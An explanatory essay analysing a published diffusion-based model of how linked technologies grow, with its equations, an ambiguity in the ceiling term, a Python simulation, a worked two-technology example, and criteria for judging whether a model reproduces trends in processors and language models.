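# Reproducing long-term trends in computing hardware and language models with a diffusion-based growth model

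## The trends, the S-curve and the idea of diffusion

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2025), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, presents a small mathematical model of how technologies influence one another's growth. Sabin Roman is at the Jožef Stefan Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Francesco Bertolotti is at LIUC – Carlo Cattaneo University. In their model, each technology grows fast at first, then slows and stops at a ceiling, which rises when related technologies are ahead. They apply it to fifty years of progress in computer processors and to the much shorter record of large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots. Their larger question is what conditions could bring another AI winter, a period when money and interest leave AI, as happened in the 1980s.

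### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in equal periods of time, and the time it takes to double is called its doubling time. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and about a million after forty. Nearly all of the increase comes in the last ten years, so on an ordinary graph the curve looks almost flat for decades and then rises steeply.

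A logarithmic scale avoids this problem. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A line that bends towards the horizontal is still rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The best-known straight line of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, used only a handful of data points to forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a rise of about 25 million times, or 24.6 doublings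 in fifty years. The count therefore doubled every 2.03 years, growing by roughly 41% a year.

A doubling time calculated from two end points is only an average. A trend that grew quickly for thirty years and slowly for the next twenty could have the same doubling time as one that grew at a constant rate, so the shape of the line between the end points matters to anyone trying to match the trend. No law of nature requires that line to stay straight. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes Moore's Law as an observed regularity, one of several in computing. For instance, the computational capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009.

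### The S-curve and its ceiling

Some of these trends have already slowed. The clock frequency of a processor, the number of cycles it runs per second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. Soon afterwards it levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz, because higher frequencies produced more heat than engineers could practically remove.

The standard description of growth that runs out of room is the logistic curve, the textbook example of an S-curve:

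dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/u)

Here y is the technology's level of development, and dy/dt is how fast that level is rising. The ceiling u is the level at which growth stops. Ecologists, who use the same equation for animal populations, call it the carrying capacity. The growth rate r determines how fast y rises when it is far below u.

While y is tiny compared with u, the bracket is close to 1 and the level grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69 divided by r. The level grows fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling, where the bracket equals one half. As y approaches u, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. The curve is a stretched S on an ordinary graph, while on a logarithmic scale it starts as a straight line and then bends until it is flat.

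Take the quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and give it a ceiling of 1,000:

| Years | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After ten years the two columns differ by about 3%, which is less than the scatter in most measurements of technology. Someone with only those ten years of data could not tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

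Computing as a whole has kept growing for far longer than any single S-curve would allow. Business strategists commonly explain this by saying that firms switch to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, so the long trend is a series of overlapping S-curves, each with its own fixed ceiling. In Roman and Bertolotti's account, by contrast, a process they call diffusion moves the old technology's ceiling, and that technology's growth picks up again.

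### Three meanings of "diffusion"

In the study of innovation, diffusion usually means the spread of a product or an idea among people. The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the field its name with his book *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. The third edition (1983) defines diffusion as the communication of an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. Rogers sorted people by how long they take to adopt. The innovators, about 2.5% of the population, come first, followed by the early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority and the laggards. Adoption times follow a bell curve, so the total number of adopters follows an S-curve over time.

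Frank Bass, a professor of marketing, turned this into a formula. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. He tested the idea on sales data for eleven consumer durables, where it gave good predictions of the size and the date of the sales peak, and went on to forecast sales of colour television sets. Di Lucchio and Modanese (2024), in *The bass diffusion model*, write his equation in one line:

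dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. The innovation coefficient p measures the tendency to buy regardless of what others do, and the imitation coefficient q measures the influence of existing owners. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million units. At launch, people who do not yet own one buy at a rate of 10% per period. Once half the market has bought, imitation adds about 20 percentage points, raising the rate to about 30%. If p were zero, the formula would be exactly the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, but adoption could not start without some initial buyers.

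Bass's ceiling is a fixed market size, and his model treats each product's sales as independent of other products. Lilien and colleagues list both as simplifying assumptions and give multimedia software as a case where the second one fails, because people needed more powerful PCs to use it. Roman and Bertolotti complain that existing models assume "relatively independent trajectories". That criticism fits Bass's 1969 model better than later ones, since Lilien and colleagues mention several extensions for growing markets and for products that depend on one another.

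The second meaning of "diffusion" is a method that AI systems use to generate images and text. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added random noise to images in a thousand small steps until only noise was left, and trained a neural network to undo the steps one by one. The network can then produce a new image from pure noise. The name comes from physics, and the method drew on ideas from thermodynamics. Some text generators work in a similar way. Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from left to right. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that instead start from a corrupted sequence, usually one full of blanks, and fill it in over several passes. A search for "diffusion" together with "language models" will turn up papers of this sort, which have no bearing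 on the growth model.

Roman and Bertolotti use "diffusion" to mean the spread of progress from one technology to another, and they note that this differs from the consumer sense of the term. Their example is the transistor, which led to many other technologies, first across the computing industry and then across the rest of the economy. They argue that as each technology develops, demand grows for related ones, which developers then create or refine.

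There is decent evidence that something like this happens. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) sorted nearly ten million US patents from 1836 to 2017 into about 650 technological domains, following the patent office's classification, and used citations between patents to work out which domains draw on which. Domains that drew on fast-growing domains grew faster themselves. To check that this wasn't an artifact of the method, they rewired the citation links at random 1,000 times. The correlation was clearly positive in the real networks and tended to strengthen over the decades, but it was around zero in the shuffled ones. Using the network also improved predictions of patenting by 20% on average over models that treated each domain separately, and by 28% when the forecaster already knew how the neighbouring domains would grow.

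This supports the general idea that progress in one technology speeds progress in others, but not the specific mechanism in the growth model. Pichler and colleagues counted patents, which measure inventive activity and only loosely reflect performance. They related a domain's growth rate to the growth rates of its neighbours, while in the growth model a technology's ceiling depends on how far ahead its neighbours are. They also measured which domains depend on which, whereas Roman and Bertolotti, who do not cite the patent study, drew their network at random, with ten technologies and an average of five neighbours each. Two neighbouring fields might also grow together simply because they share customers or research budgets.

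### What Roman and Bertolotti set out to show

The journal received the manuscript on 23 July 2025, accepted it on 30 September and published it on 12 November. A preprint with nearly the same text, Roman and Bertolotti (2026), *Toward a new AI winter*, appeared on arXiv in February 2026. The European Union and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the work.

It contains three models. The pure diffusion model, or diffusion model for short, links technologies in a network. Each technology follows an S-curve, and its ceiling rises while its neighbours lead it. The business cycle model tracks supply, demand and investment for a single product, and begins to oscillate when investment is too strong. The third model combines the other two into a market of linked technologies, where high investment or high diffusion causes irregular booms and busts.

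In *Diffusion of technological innovation on networks leads to chaotic boom-bust cycles*, a short conference abstract about the same project, Roman and Bertolotti name four patterns in technological development: growth, diffusion, saturation and obsolescence. The diffusion model covers only the first three. Its ceilings can rise but never fall, so a technology that starts below its ceiling may stall for good but cannot decline the way the vacuum tube and the film camera did.

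Roman and Bertolotti make their claim about long-term trends only for the diffusion model. The abstract says it allows them to "reproduce long-term trends seen in computing technology and large language models", and they later call it representative of the long-term growth of the entire computer industry. Yet they also describe the study as theoretical and say that their parameters, including the growth and diffusion rates, are "not intended to be a faithful calibration to real systems". Calibrating the model would have meant choosing its parameters so that its output matched measured data. Instead, they compared the shapes of its curves by eye with two graphs of real data, one of processor measurements since 1970 and one of the text used to train language models. "Reproduce" is a strong word for this comparison, and whether it is justified depends on what counts as a match.

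The most interesting part of the claim is that a stalled technology can start growing again. Suppose a technology has reached its ceiling. Its growth rate r is unchanged, but it has no room left to grow. Its neighbours keep growing, and as long as they are ahead, their lead raises its ceiling. This opens a gap between its level and its ceiling, so the bracket in the S-curve equation rises above zero and growth resumes. If the neighbours are not ahead, the ceiling stays where it is and growth does not resume. The paper argues that, outside the model, new technologies, new products or extra demand (from marketing or a growing population, for example) can make an older technology worth developing again.

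The paper's example from processors is the plateau in clock frequency and in single-thread performance, the speed at which a chip runs one sequence of instructions. Growth resumed when manufacturers began putting several processing cores on each chip. The example seems less tidy than the paper suggests, because multicore chips raised the total work a processor could do while clock frequency stayed about the same. Whether this counts as a restart depends on whether y stands for clock frequency or for the total work the processor can do.

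Lighting is a clearer example. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that technologies tend to improve in spurts, with long pauses in between. In one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which kept improving every few years. Then, after almost two decades, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in front. As the diffusion model predicts, a stalled technology started improving again while a related one was ahead of it. But the two were rivals, and arc discharge's lead may have had little to do with the revival.

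The restart is still a conjecture for language models. Roman and Bertolotti suggest that shortages of computing power or training data could interrupt progress, and that advances in neighbouring areas, such as data practices and the infrastructure for deploying models, would then raise the ceiling and start the next phase. They say the data so far show only the first part of this pattern, with no stall yet.

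## The equations and how to run them

The diffusion model tracks two numbers for each technology, its level y and its ceiling u. In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti write one pair of equations that applies to every technology i in the network:

dy_i/dt = r · y_i · (1 − y_i/u_i)

du_i/dt = σ · ReLU(Σ y_k − y_i), with the sum running over the neighbours k of i

The top line is the logistic curve again, except that the ceiling can now move. The bottom line moves it.

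### What each term does

The level can stand for performance, production volume or demand for a product. Roman and Bertolotti leave the choice open, and the equations are the same in each case. With r = 0.01, a technology far below its ceiling doubles about every 69 time units. If it starts at 5 under a fixed ceiling of 100, it needs about 294 units to reach 50 and another 294 to reach 95. A technology that starts at zero stays there, because the upper equation multiplies everything by y_i.

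In the lower equation, the ceiling rises at a rate equal to the diffusion rate σ times the neighbours' total lead. If the neighbours lead by 50 in total and σ is 0.01, the ceiling rises by 0.5 per time unit. This rate does not depend on the ceiling's height, so a constant lead makes the ceiling grow linearly rather than exponentially.

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function used in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here it stops a ceiling from falling when a technology is ahead of its neighbours. Roman and Bertolotti chose it so that development would never go backwards, as in the processor trends they had plotted.

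Two technologies are neighbours if the network links them. The links have no direction, so if batteries and phones are neighbours, each influences the other equally strongly. Every technology also has the same r and σ. Roman and Bertolotti chose this for simplicity, so that any differences between technologies come from the network and the starting levels.

### The published settings

The baseline values are few enough to fit in a small table.

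| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Technologies | 10 |
| Neighbours of each technology | 5, linked at random |
| Growth rate r | 0.01 |
| Diffusion rate σ | 0.01 |
| Starting ceiling | 100 |
| Starting level | between 0 and 10 |
| Solver | fourth-order Runge-Kutta, step 0.25 |

A Runge-Kutta solver moves the system forward in small steps. At each step, the fourth-order version calculates the slopes once at the start, twice in the middle and once at the end, then takes a weighted average. The step of 0.25 is much smaller than these rates require, since a technology needs almost 280 such steps to double even when nothing limits its growth. A step twenty times as long would give nearly the same curves. Roman and Bertolotti used Julia's DifferentialEquations library. Its RK4 solver adjusts the step size unless the user turns that off, which matters only for reproducing the curves digit for digit.

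The article doesn't give enough information to reproduce its results digit for digit. The baseline table gives r = σ = 0.01, but the graphs that compare fast and slow growth use other values, which Roman and Bertolotti do not report. They also don't give the random network they drew or say how they drew the starting levels. A uniform draw between 0 and 10 is the natural guess for the starting levels. It should exclude zero, because a technology that starts at zero would never grow, while its ceiling would keep rising forever.

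With these settings, the network is connected for every draw, so any technology can influence any other through a chain of neighbours. A group with no links to the rest would need at least six members, because each member would need five neighbours inside the group, and ten technologies cannot split into two such groups.

Roman and Bertolotti report similar results for other network sizes and other average numbers of neighbours. They also tried star-shaped networks, where one hub links to all the rest, and scale-free ones, where a few hubs have most of the links. For the diffusion model, they mention these checks but give no numbers.

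### Two ways to read the sum

The lower equation is ambiguous because its sum is printed over "y_k − y_i" without brackets, and the choice of reading changes the model's long-run behaviour.

**Reading A** sums the neighbours' leads, where a lead is the neighbour's level minus the technology's own level. With five neighbours, this subtracts the technology's own level five times.

**Reading B** sums the levels. Add up the five neighbours' levels, then subtract the technology's own level once.

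Suppose a technology is at 100 and its five neighbours are all at 30. Under A, the leads add up to −350, which ReLU turns into zero, so the ceiling does not change. Under B, the sum is 150 − 100 = 50, so with σ = 0.01 the ceiling rises by 0.5 per time unit, even though the technology is more than three times as advanced as any of its neighbours.

Under A, a technology's ceiling rises only when its neighbours' average level is above its own, so the ceiling of the network's leader never rises while it leads. If a connected network stops changing, all its technologies must be at the same level. This is because the ceiling of the lowest technology is no longer rising, so its neighbours' leads over it add up to zero or less. None of them is below it, so each lead must be zero, and the neighbours are also at the lowest level. The same argument applies to their neighbours, and so on through the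 network.

Under B the network cannot reach a steady state. The quantity inside the ReLU, summed over all ten technologies, is four times the sum of all the levels, because each level is added five times as a neighbour and subtracted once. This total is positive, so at least one ceiling is always rising.

For identical technologies the growth under B has a simple formula. Let each have k neighbours, all at the same level y. The ceiling then rises at the rate σ(k − 1)y. After a while the level and the ceiling grow at the same percentage rate g, and the level stays at a fixed fraction q of the ceiling. The upper equation gives g = r(1 − q) and the lower one gives g = σ(k − 1)q. Solving the two together:

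g = rσ(k − 1) / (r + σ(k − 1))

With r = σ = 0.01 and five neighbours, the growth rate g is 0.008 per time unit, so the level doubles every 87 units. It stays at a fifth of its ceiling.

Suppose all ten technologies start at 5. Under A, none has a lead, no ceiling ever moves, and all ten follow an ordinary S-curve to 100. Under B, they reach about 59 million after 2,000 time units and keep growing.

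By the usual convention, a sum sign applies only to the term right after it, up to the next plus or minus, so the printed equation is B. The reported results, however, fit only A. Roman and Bertolotti describe technologies that grow, saturate and stagnate, which never happens under B. In the published version of *Toward a new AI winter*, they also report that the ceilings settle in the stable regime of their third model, which adds supply and investment to the same ceiling equation. Under B, one ceiling or another would have to keep rising there too. In their conference abstract, they had already listed saturation among the patterns to explain.

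The word "diffusion" also supports reading A. In the standard equation for heat spreading through a network, the flow into each point depends on the sum of the temperature differences between its neighbours and itself, which is reading A without the ReLU. Unlike a point that passes heat to its neighbours, a leading technology in this model loses nothing when it lifts them.

All this strongly supports A but doesn't confirm it. Roman and Bertolotti's data statement refers to a deposit on Zenodo, an open repository for research files (record 17335983), and they write that their code has options for different network shapes. Checking the line of that code that computes the sum would show whether A is right, so anyone rerunning the model should do that first.

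A variant of reading A would apply ReLU to each neighbour's lead separately, so that neighbours that are behind don't cancel out one that is ahead. This is a different model from the printed equation, which applies ReLU to the whole sum. For example, if a technology is at 50, with one neighbour at 100 and four at 30, the leads are +50 and four times −20, which add up to −30. Under reading A the ceiling therefore doesn't change, but in the variant the neighbour at 100 raises it.

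### A short program

The model is small enough to run in a few lines of Python. This version takes the reading as an option:

```python
import numpy as np
import networkx as nx

def slopes(y, u, links, r, sigma, reading):
    neighbours = links @ y              # sum of the neighbours' levels
    count = links.sum(axis=1)           # number of neighbours
    own = count * y if reading == "A" else y
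    dy = r * y * (1 - y / u)
    du = sigma * np.maximum(neighbours - own, 0)
    return dy, du

def run(y, u, links, r=0.01, sigma=0.01, reading="A", h=0.25, steps=8000):
    p = (links, r, sigma, reading)
    for _ in range(steps):
        a1, b1 = slopes(y, u, *p)
        a2, b2 = slopes(y + h/2*a1, u + h/2*b1, *p)
        a3, b3 = slopes(y + h/2*a2, u + h/2*b2, *p)
        a4, b4 = slopes(y + h*a3, u + h*b3, *p)
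        y = y + h/6 * (a1 + 2*a2 + 2*a3 + a4)
        u = u + h/6 * (b1 + 2*b2 + 2*b3 + b4)
    return y, u

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
links = nx.to_numpy_array(nx.random_regular_graph(5, 10, seed=1))
start = rng.uniform(0, 10, 10)
print(run(start, np.full(10, 100.0), links))
```

The 8,000 steps cover 2,000 time units. Starting all ten technologies at 5 is a good test of any implementation, because the two readings should then give 100 and about 59 million. A test with only two technologies won't distinguish the readings, because each technology then has one neighbour, and subtracting its own level once per neighbour is the same as subtracting it once.

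The results depend on the starting levels, so a single run is not very informative. Under A, all growth beyond the original ceiling of 100 comes from differences between technologies. If all technologies start at the same level, they remain equal and diffusion never begins. Comparisons of parameter values should therefore use many random starts, with the same set of starts for every setting.

### Only the ratio of the two rates sets the levels

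The model seems to have two important parameters, but changing the unit of time removes one of them. Measure time in units of 1/r by defining s = r · t. Dividing both equations by r gives:

dy_i/ds = y_i · (1 − y_i/u_i)

du_i/ds = (σ/r) · ReLU(Σ y_k − y_i)

The growth rate r no longer appears in the upper equation, and only the ratio σ/r remains in the lower one. Doubling both r and σ makes the same history happen twice as fast, with the same levels along the way. Raising r alone makes rescaled time run faster and also lowers σ/r.

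The number 100 is also arbitrary, because the equations still hold if every level and every ceiling is multiplied by the same factor. Once the network is fixed, the outcome depends only on σ/r and on the fraction of its ceiling at which each technology starts. The model has no natural unit of time or level, so anyone comparing it with real data has to supply both.

### A worked example with two technologies

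Roman and Bertolotti give no worked example, so the numbers here come from solving the equations for the smallest possible network, two technologies, Early and Late, that are each other's only neighbour. Early starts at 10 and Late at 1, and both have a ceiling of 100. The published settings produce about the same tenfold gap, since the lowest of ten uniform draws between 0 and 10 is 0.9 on average and the highest is 9.1.

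With r = σ = 0.01, the run goes like this:

| Time | Early: level | Early: ceiling | Late: level | Late: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 45 | 100 | 7 | 143 |
| 400 | 86 | 100 | 42 | 239 |
| 508 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 265 |
| 708 | 136 | 199 | 213 | 265 |
| 947 | 260 | 307 | 260 | 265 |
| 1,320 | 306 | 307 | 306 | 315 |
| End | 316 | 316 | 316 | 316 |

Early follows a normal S-curve and has almost stalled by time 508, when it is growing by about 0.05% per unit of time. Meanwhile, Early's lead has been raising Late's ceiling, so Late overtakes it. Late's lead then raises Early's ceiling, and by time 758 Early is growing by 0.32% per unit. The model is meant to produce this stall and restart. Early retakes the lead at time 947, Late passes it again at 1,320, and the two settle together at about 316.

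The size of the first lift has an upper limit that anyone can calculate by hand. While Early leads, Late's ceiling rises by σ times the gap between them, added up over time. Suppose for a moment that Late's ceiling stayed at 100. On a logistic curve, the distance below the ceiling, added up over all time, equals (100/r) · ln(100/start), where ln is the natural logarithm. For Late this is (100/r) · ln 100 and for Early (100/r) · ln 10. The accumulated gap between the two is the difference, (100/r) · ln 10, so the lift would be:

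(σ/r) · 100 · ln 10

This is 230 when σ = r and 23 when σ = r/10. The real lift is smaller, because a rising ceiling helps Late grow faster and close the gap sooner. The lift was about 165 in the run above and is about 20 with σ = r/10.

The limit depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the starting levels, so a technology that starts very low can gain a lot. If Late started at 0.1 instead of 1, the limit would double. The limit also depends on the number of neighbours. In the published network, with nine technologies starting at 10 and one at 1, the lagging technology has five neighbours ahead of it, and the limit is five times as high, about 1,150. A ten-technology run with the baseline rates can therefore settle well above 316.

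Once the two technologies are close together and close to their ceilings, the equations simplify. Each level then moves towards its ceiling at a rate of roughly r times the remaining distance. Let D be Early's level minus Late's. D changes at r times the difference between the two ceilings, less rD. The difference between the ceilings itself shrinks at the rate σD, because whichever technology is behind gets the lift. Combining the two gives:

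D″ + rD′ + rσD = 0

Here D′ is the rate of change of the gap and D″ is the rate of change of D′. Physicists use the same equation for a weight on a spring with friction. If the friction is weak compared with the spring, the weight swings back and forth past the middle. If it is strong, the weight returns slowly to the middle without crossing it. Similarly, the two technologies overtake each other in turn only if σ is greater than r/4, though the gap shrinks toward zero in either case. With σ = r, each swing is about a sixth as large as the one before, so the lead changes in the table soon become too small to notice.

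That result holds only for small gaps near the ceiling, and the example does not start there. With σ = r/10, well below the dividing line, Late must still overtake Early once, because Early cannot go above 100 while it leads and Late's ceiling is already higher than that. Late then stays ahead and rises to its ceiling of about 120, while Early slowly approaches the same level from below without ever passing it. With r = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, Early needs nearly 900 time units to close 63% of the remaining gap, so a run of 2,000 units would stop too soon.

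### Fast growth and early stagnation

The most surprising result Roman and Bertolotti report for the diffusion model is that technologies kept growing for much longer in a network with a low growth rate and a high diffusion rate than in one with the rates reversed, where they stagnated. All the technologies in the low-growth network also ended up at significantly higher levels.

The ratio σ/r explains this. The slower a lagging technology grows, the longer it takes to catch up, and the more its neighbours' lead raises its ceiling in the meantime.

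Early and Late show the same effect, but faster growth puts both ahead at first, so whether it gives a higher level depends on when the runs are compared. With r raised to 0.1 and σ kept at 0.01, Late passes Early at about time 64 instead of 508, and by time 300 both are within 2 of their final level of 120. In the baseline run at time 300, Early is at 69 and Late only at 18. Baseline Late rises above 120 at about time 550 and baseline Early at about time 670, and the baseline run then continues to 316.

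Roman and Bertolotti changed both rates at once, so their comparison mixes two effects that the rescaling separates. The lower final level comes from the lower ratio σ/r, and part of the earlier stall comes from the whole process running faster. If r and σ both rose tenfold, every technology would stall ten times sooner at the same level.

Roman and Bertolotti interpret the result economically. They compare fast growth and slow diffusion to a market with strong incentives for corporate growth, many mergers, and long-lasting patents and copyrights. Their example is private AI development, which they say may be prone to "premature saturation". They compare slow growth and fast diffusion to universities, which share code, data and findings openly. They add that the result ignores influences from outside the market.

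I put less weight on the comparison than they do, since the model contains no firms, patents or universities, and nobody has measured r or σ for either kind of institution. The two rates are also independent in the model but may not be in reality. A company that improves its chips quickly may also give its suppliers and customers more to work with, and then r and σ would rise together. This objection doesn't affect the less surprising half of the result, that more diffusion at the same growth rate leads to a higher final level.

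In a second test, Roman and Bertolotti raised the growth rate of only one technology, and they report a noticeable decline in overall development. In the two-technology network, the outcome depends on which technology speeds up. In the extreme case, one grows so fast that it is always at its ceiling, while the other keeps r = σ = 0.01. If Late is the fast one, the pair settles at about 265 instead of 316, a decline like the one they report, because Late jumps straight to 100 and Early, starting at 10, soon catches up. If Early is the fast one, the pair settles at about 475, because Early sits at 100 from the start and Late, starting from 1, gets a large lift during the long time it takes to catch up.

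A network of ten technologies may behave differently from a pair. Still, Roman and Bertolotti do not report which technology they sped up or its starting value, and a different choice might not have produced a decline. Repeating the test for each of the ten technologies, with many random starting values, would show whether the decline is typical.

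## How to judge whether a model reproduces a trend

The stall and restart in the two-technology run look a lot like the history of the microprocessor, but the run used invented rates and starting levels. How much the resemblance matters depends on which of three claims "reproduce" refers to.

The weakest claim is a shape match, where the simulated curves bend, flatten and recover roughly as the measured ones do, whatever their dates and heights. A calibrated match is stronger, because the modeller has found parameters that bring the output close to the measured values in real units and years. The strongest claim is a forecast, where the output comes close to data not used to choose the parameters. A model can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, a polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point of a fifty-year record and still be far off in year fifty-one.

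In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti claim that their simulated curves match the shape of the data. They call this "a qualitative comparison", say they did not calibrate the model, and describe it as "not predictive in a temporal sense". But they also aimed to "reproduce observed phenomena in a minimal way" and so give a simple account of cause and effect.

### What a minimal model is good for

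Roman and Bertolotti cite Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008), which lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, the first of which is to explain. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, he points out, but can't be used to predict the day of the next one. He also defends simple models that are wrong in detail, such as the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, which ecologists still teach because they show why the two populations rise and fall in cycles. And when a model's assumptions are written down, others can change them and see what happens. With the diffusion model, for example, anyone can check that the final levels depend on σ/r, which would be hard to do with a verbal theory of how technologies help one another.

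*Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, 2017), a handbook chapter, separates theoretical exposition, prediction, explanation, description and illustration, and warns that a model built for one purpose may need rechecking, or even rebuilding, before it serves another. The diffusion model does well as theoretical exposition, which means working out what a set of assumptions implies. Matching the shape of a trend is not enough to show that the model explains the computer industry, because a plateau followed by new growth could also come from a new product generation on its own S-curve, a burst of funding, or engineers switching to a different measure of performance.

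Epstein's defence does not excuse a modeller from testing either. He says that explicit models can be calibrated to historical cases where data exist, and processors have fifty years of data. The case for leaving a model uncalibrated is much stronger when nobody has measured what it describes.

### List the failures in advance

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit means little on its own. A reader also needs to know what range of outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether other plausible results would have fitted just as well. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, sums this up by requiring that the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

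The diffusion model can fail to reproduce a trend. A technology's percentage growth rate is r(1 − y/u), where y is its level and u is its ceiling. This rate never exceeds r, which is the same for every technology. The published starting levels are at most a tenth of the ceiling, so early growth is already at least 0.9r and has little room to accelerate.

| Pattern in the data | Can the diffusion model produce it? |
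|---|---|
| A straight line on a logarithmic scale, then a bend | Yes |
| A plateau, then new growth | Yes, if the neighbours get ahead |
| A fall from a peak | No |
| Growth that speeds up to twice its early rate | No, the limit is about 1.11 times |
| Two technologies, one growing twice as fast as the other from the start | No, unless each has its own r |

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports a trend that would count against the diffusion model, which cannot produce a decline. The number of active AI research ideas follows logistic curves, and each breakthrough raises the ceiling, much as in the diffusion model. Near the end of each cycle, however, the number drops below the ceiling. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and severe after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

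The list of features to reproduce has to come before the comparison, and here the order is partly wrong. Roman and Bertolotti saw in the processor graph that growth is steady, can level off and can resume, and then chose a logistic equation with a ceiling that never falls. That equation builds in steady growth and levelling off, so finding them in the output is no evidence for the model. Resumed growth is more interesting because it depends on the network and does not happen in every run.

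To measure how often the model produces a stall followed by a restart, one can run it a thousand times with random networks, starting levels and values of σ/r, and count the runs that contain this pattern. The count needs a fixed definition that isn't loosened after seeing the data, for example growth falling below a tenth of r and later rising above a quarter of r. The Early technology in the two-technology run meets this definition. If nearly every run has a restart, the model would at least have trouble reproducing technologies that stall permanently. If almost none does, the match depends on special settings.

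### Count what the modeller can adjust

A straight line on a logarithmic scale has two adjustable numbers and a logistic curve has three. The published diffusion model has 13, made up of two rates, ten starting levels and one starting ceiling shared by all the technologies. Giving each technology its own ceiling raises the total to 22.

Ten technologies form 45 pairs, and the network links 25 of them. Even if every technology must have exactly five neighbours, there are 66,462,606 ways to draw the links. A modeller who tries many networks and keeps the one that fits best is fitting parameters in addition to the numerical ones in the equations.

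One common way to penalise extra parameters is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it is, apart from a constant,

n · ln(S/n) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and S the sum of the squared errors. The model with the lower score wins. With 50 annual measurements, each extra parameter costs 3.9 points. To beat a straight line, the 13-parameter diffusion model would have to cut S to about 42% of the line's value, and the 22-parameter version would have to cut it to about 21%. Neither figure charges anything for the choice of network.

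*Predicting GPU Performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies this discipline to data on 1,948 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, released between 2006 and 2021. It started with 21 candidate features and used the BIC to select two, transistor size and the number of cores. It also tried curved trends for the features, but none raised R-squared, the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, by as much as 0.01 over a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some of the curved fits also predicted, absurdly, that values would fall below their present level.

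Counting data points overstates how well a model has been tested, for two reasons. Fifty yearly values on a smooth trend are not fifty independent tests, because the value for 2000 can be largely predicted from the value for 1999. The second reason applies only to network models. If the data cover five technologies and the simulation has ten, there are no data to check the other five, so the modeller can choose their starting levels to make them lift a stalled technology at about the right date.

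### Choose how to measure a miss

Whether a fit looks good can depend on whether its errors are measured on raw or logarithmic values. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years for fifty years, and the model's output is 10% too low every year. On raw values, the squared error doubles each year, so the final year contributes half of the total, the last five years contribute 97%, and everything before the last ten years contributes about 0.1%. On logarithmic values, every year counts the same, and the last five years contribute about a tenth.

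When a trend spans many powers of ten, a fit on raw values is in effect a fit to the last few points, and it could miss the 1970s by a factor of three without visibly changing the score. Logarithmic errors are the better default for such a trend, but they count a shaky early measurement as much as a careful recent one. Equal weights can also hide a ceiling, because most of the information about it comes from the recent points. It's safest to choose the scale before fitting and to report errors on both.

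R-squared is a poor guide for anything that rises steeply. For example, eleven yearly values might come from a perfect logistic curve that starts out doubling every two years and has just reached half its ceiling. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has an R-squared of 0.994, but ten years later the line is at almost ten times the ceiling, while the curve is at 97% of it.

### Compare with simple rivals on unseen data

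A good score needs something to compare it with. The obvious rival is a plain exponential, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms. The other standard rival is a random walk with drift:

z_t = z_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here z_t is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n_t is that year's random shock. The random walk's ten-year forecast is the latest value plus ten times μ. After an unusual year, a trend-line forecast returns immediately to the line, while in a random walk the shock stays in the level permanently. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used trend lines, and its forecast for solar electricity starts with a sudden drop because costs had recently risen above the long-term line.

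"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tests six formulas for how costs fall, using yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies in series of 10 to 39 years. For each possible cutoff year, it fits the formulas to the earlier data only, forecasts the later costs and scores the logarithmic error, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons.

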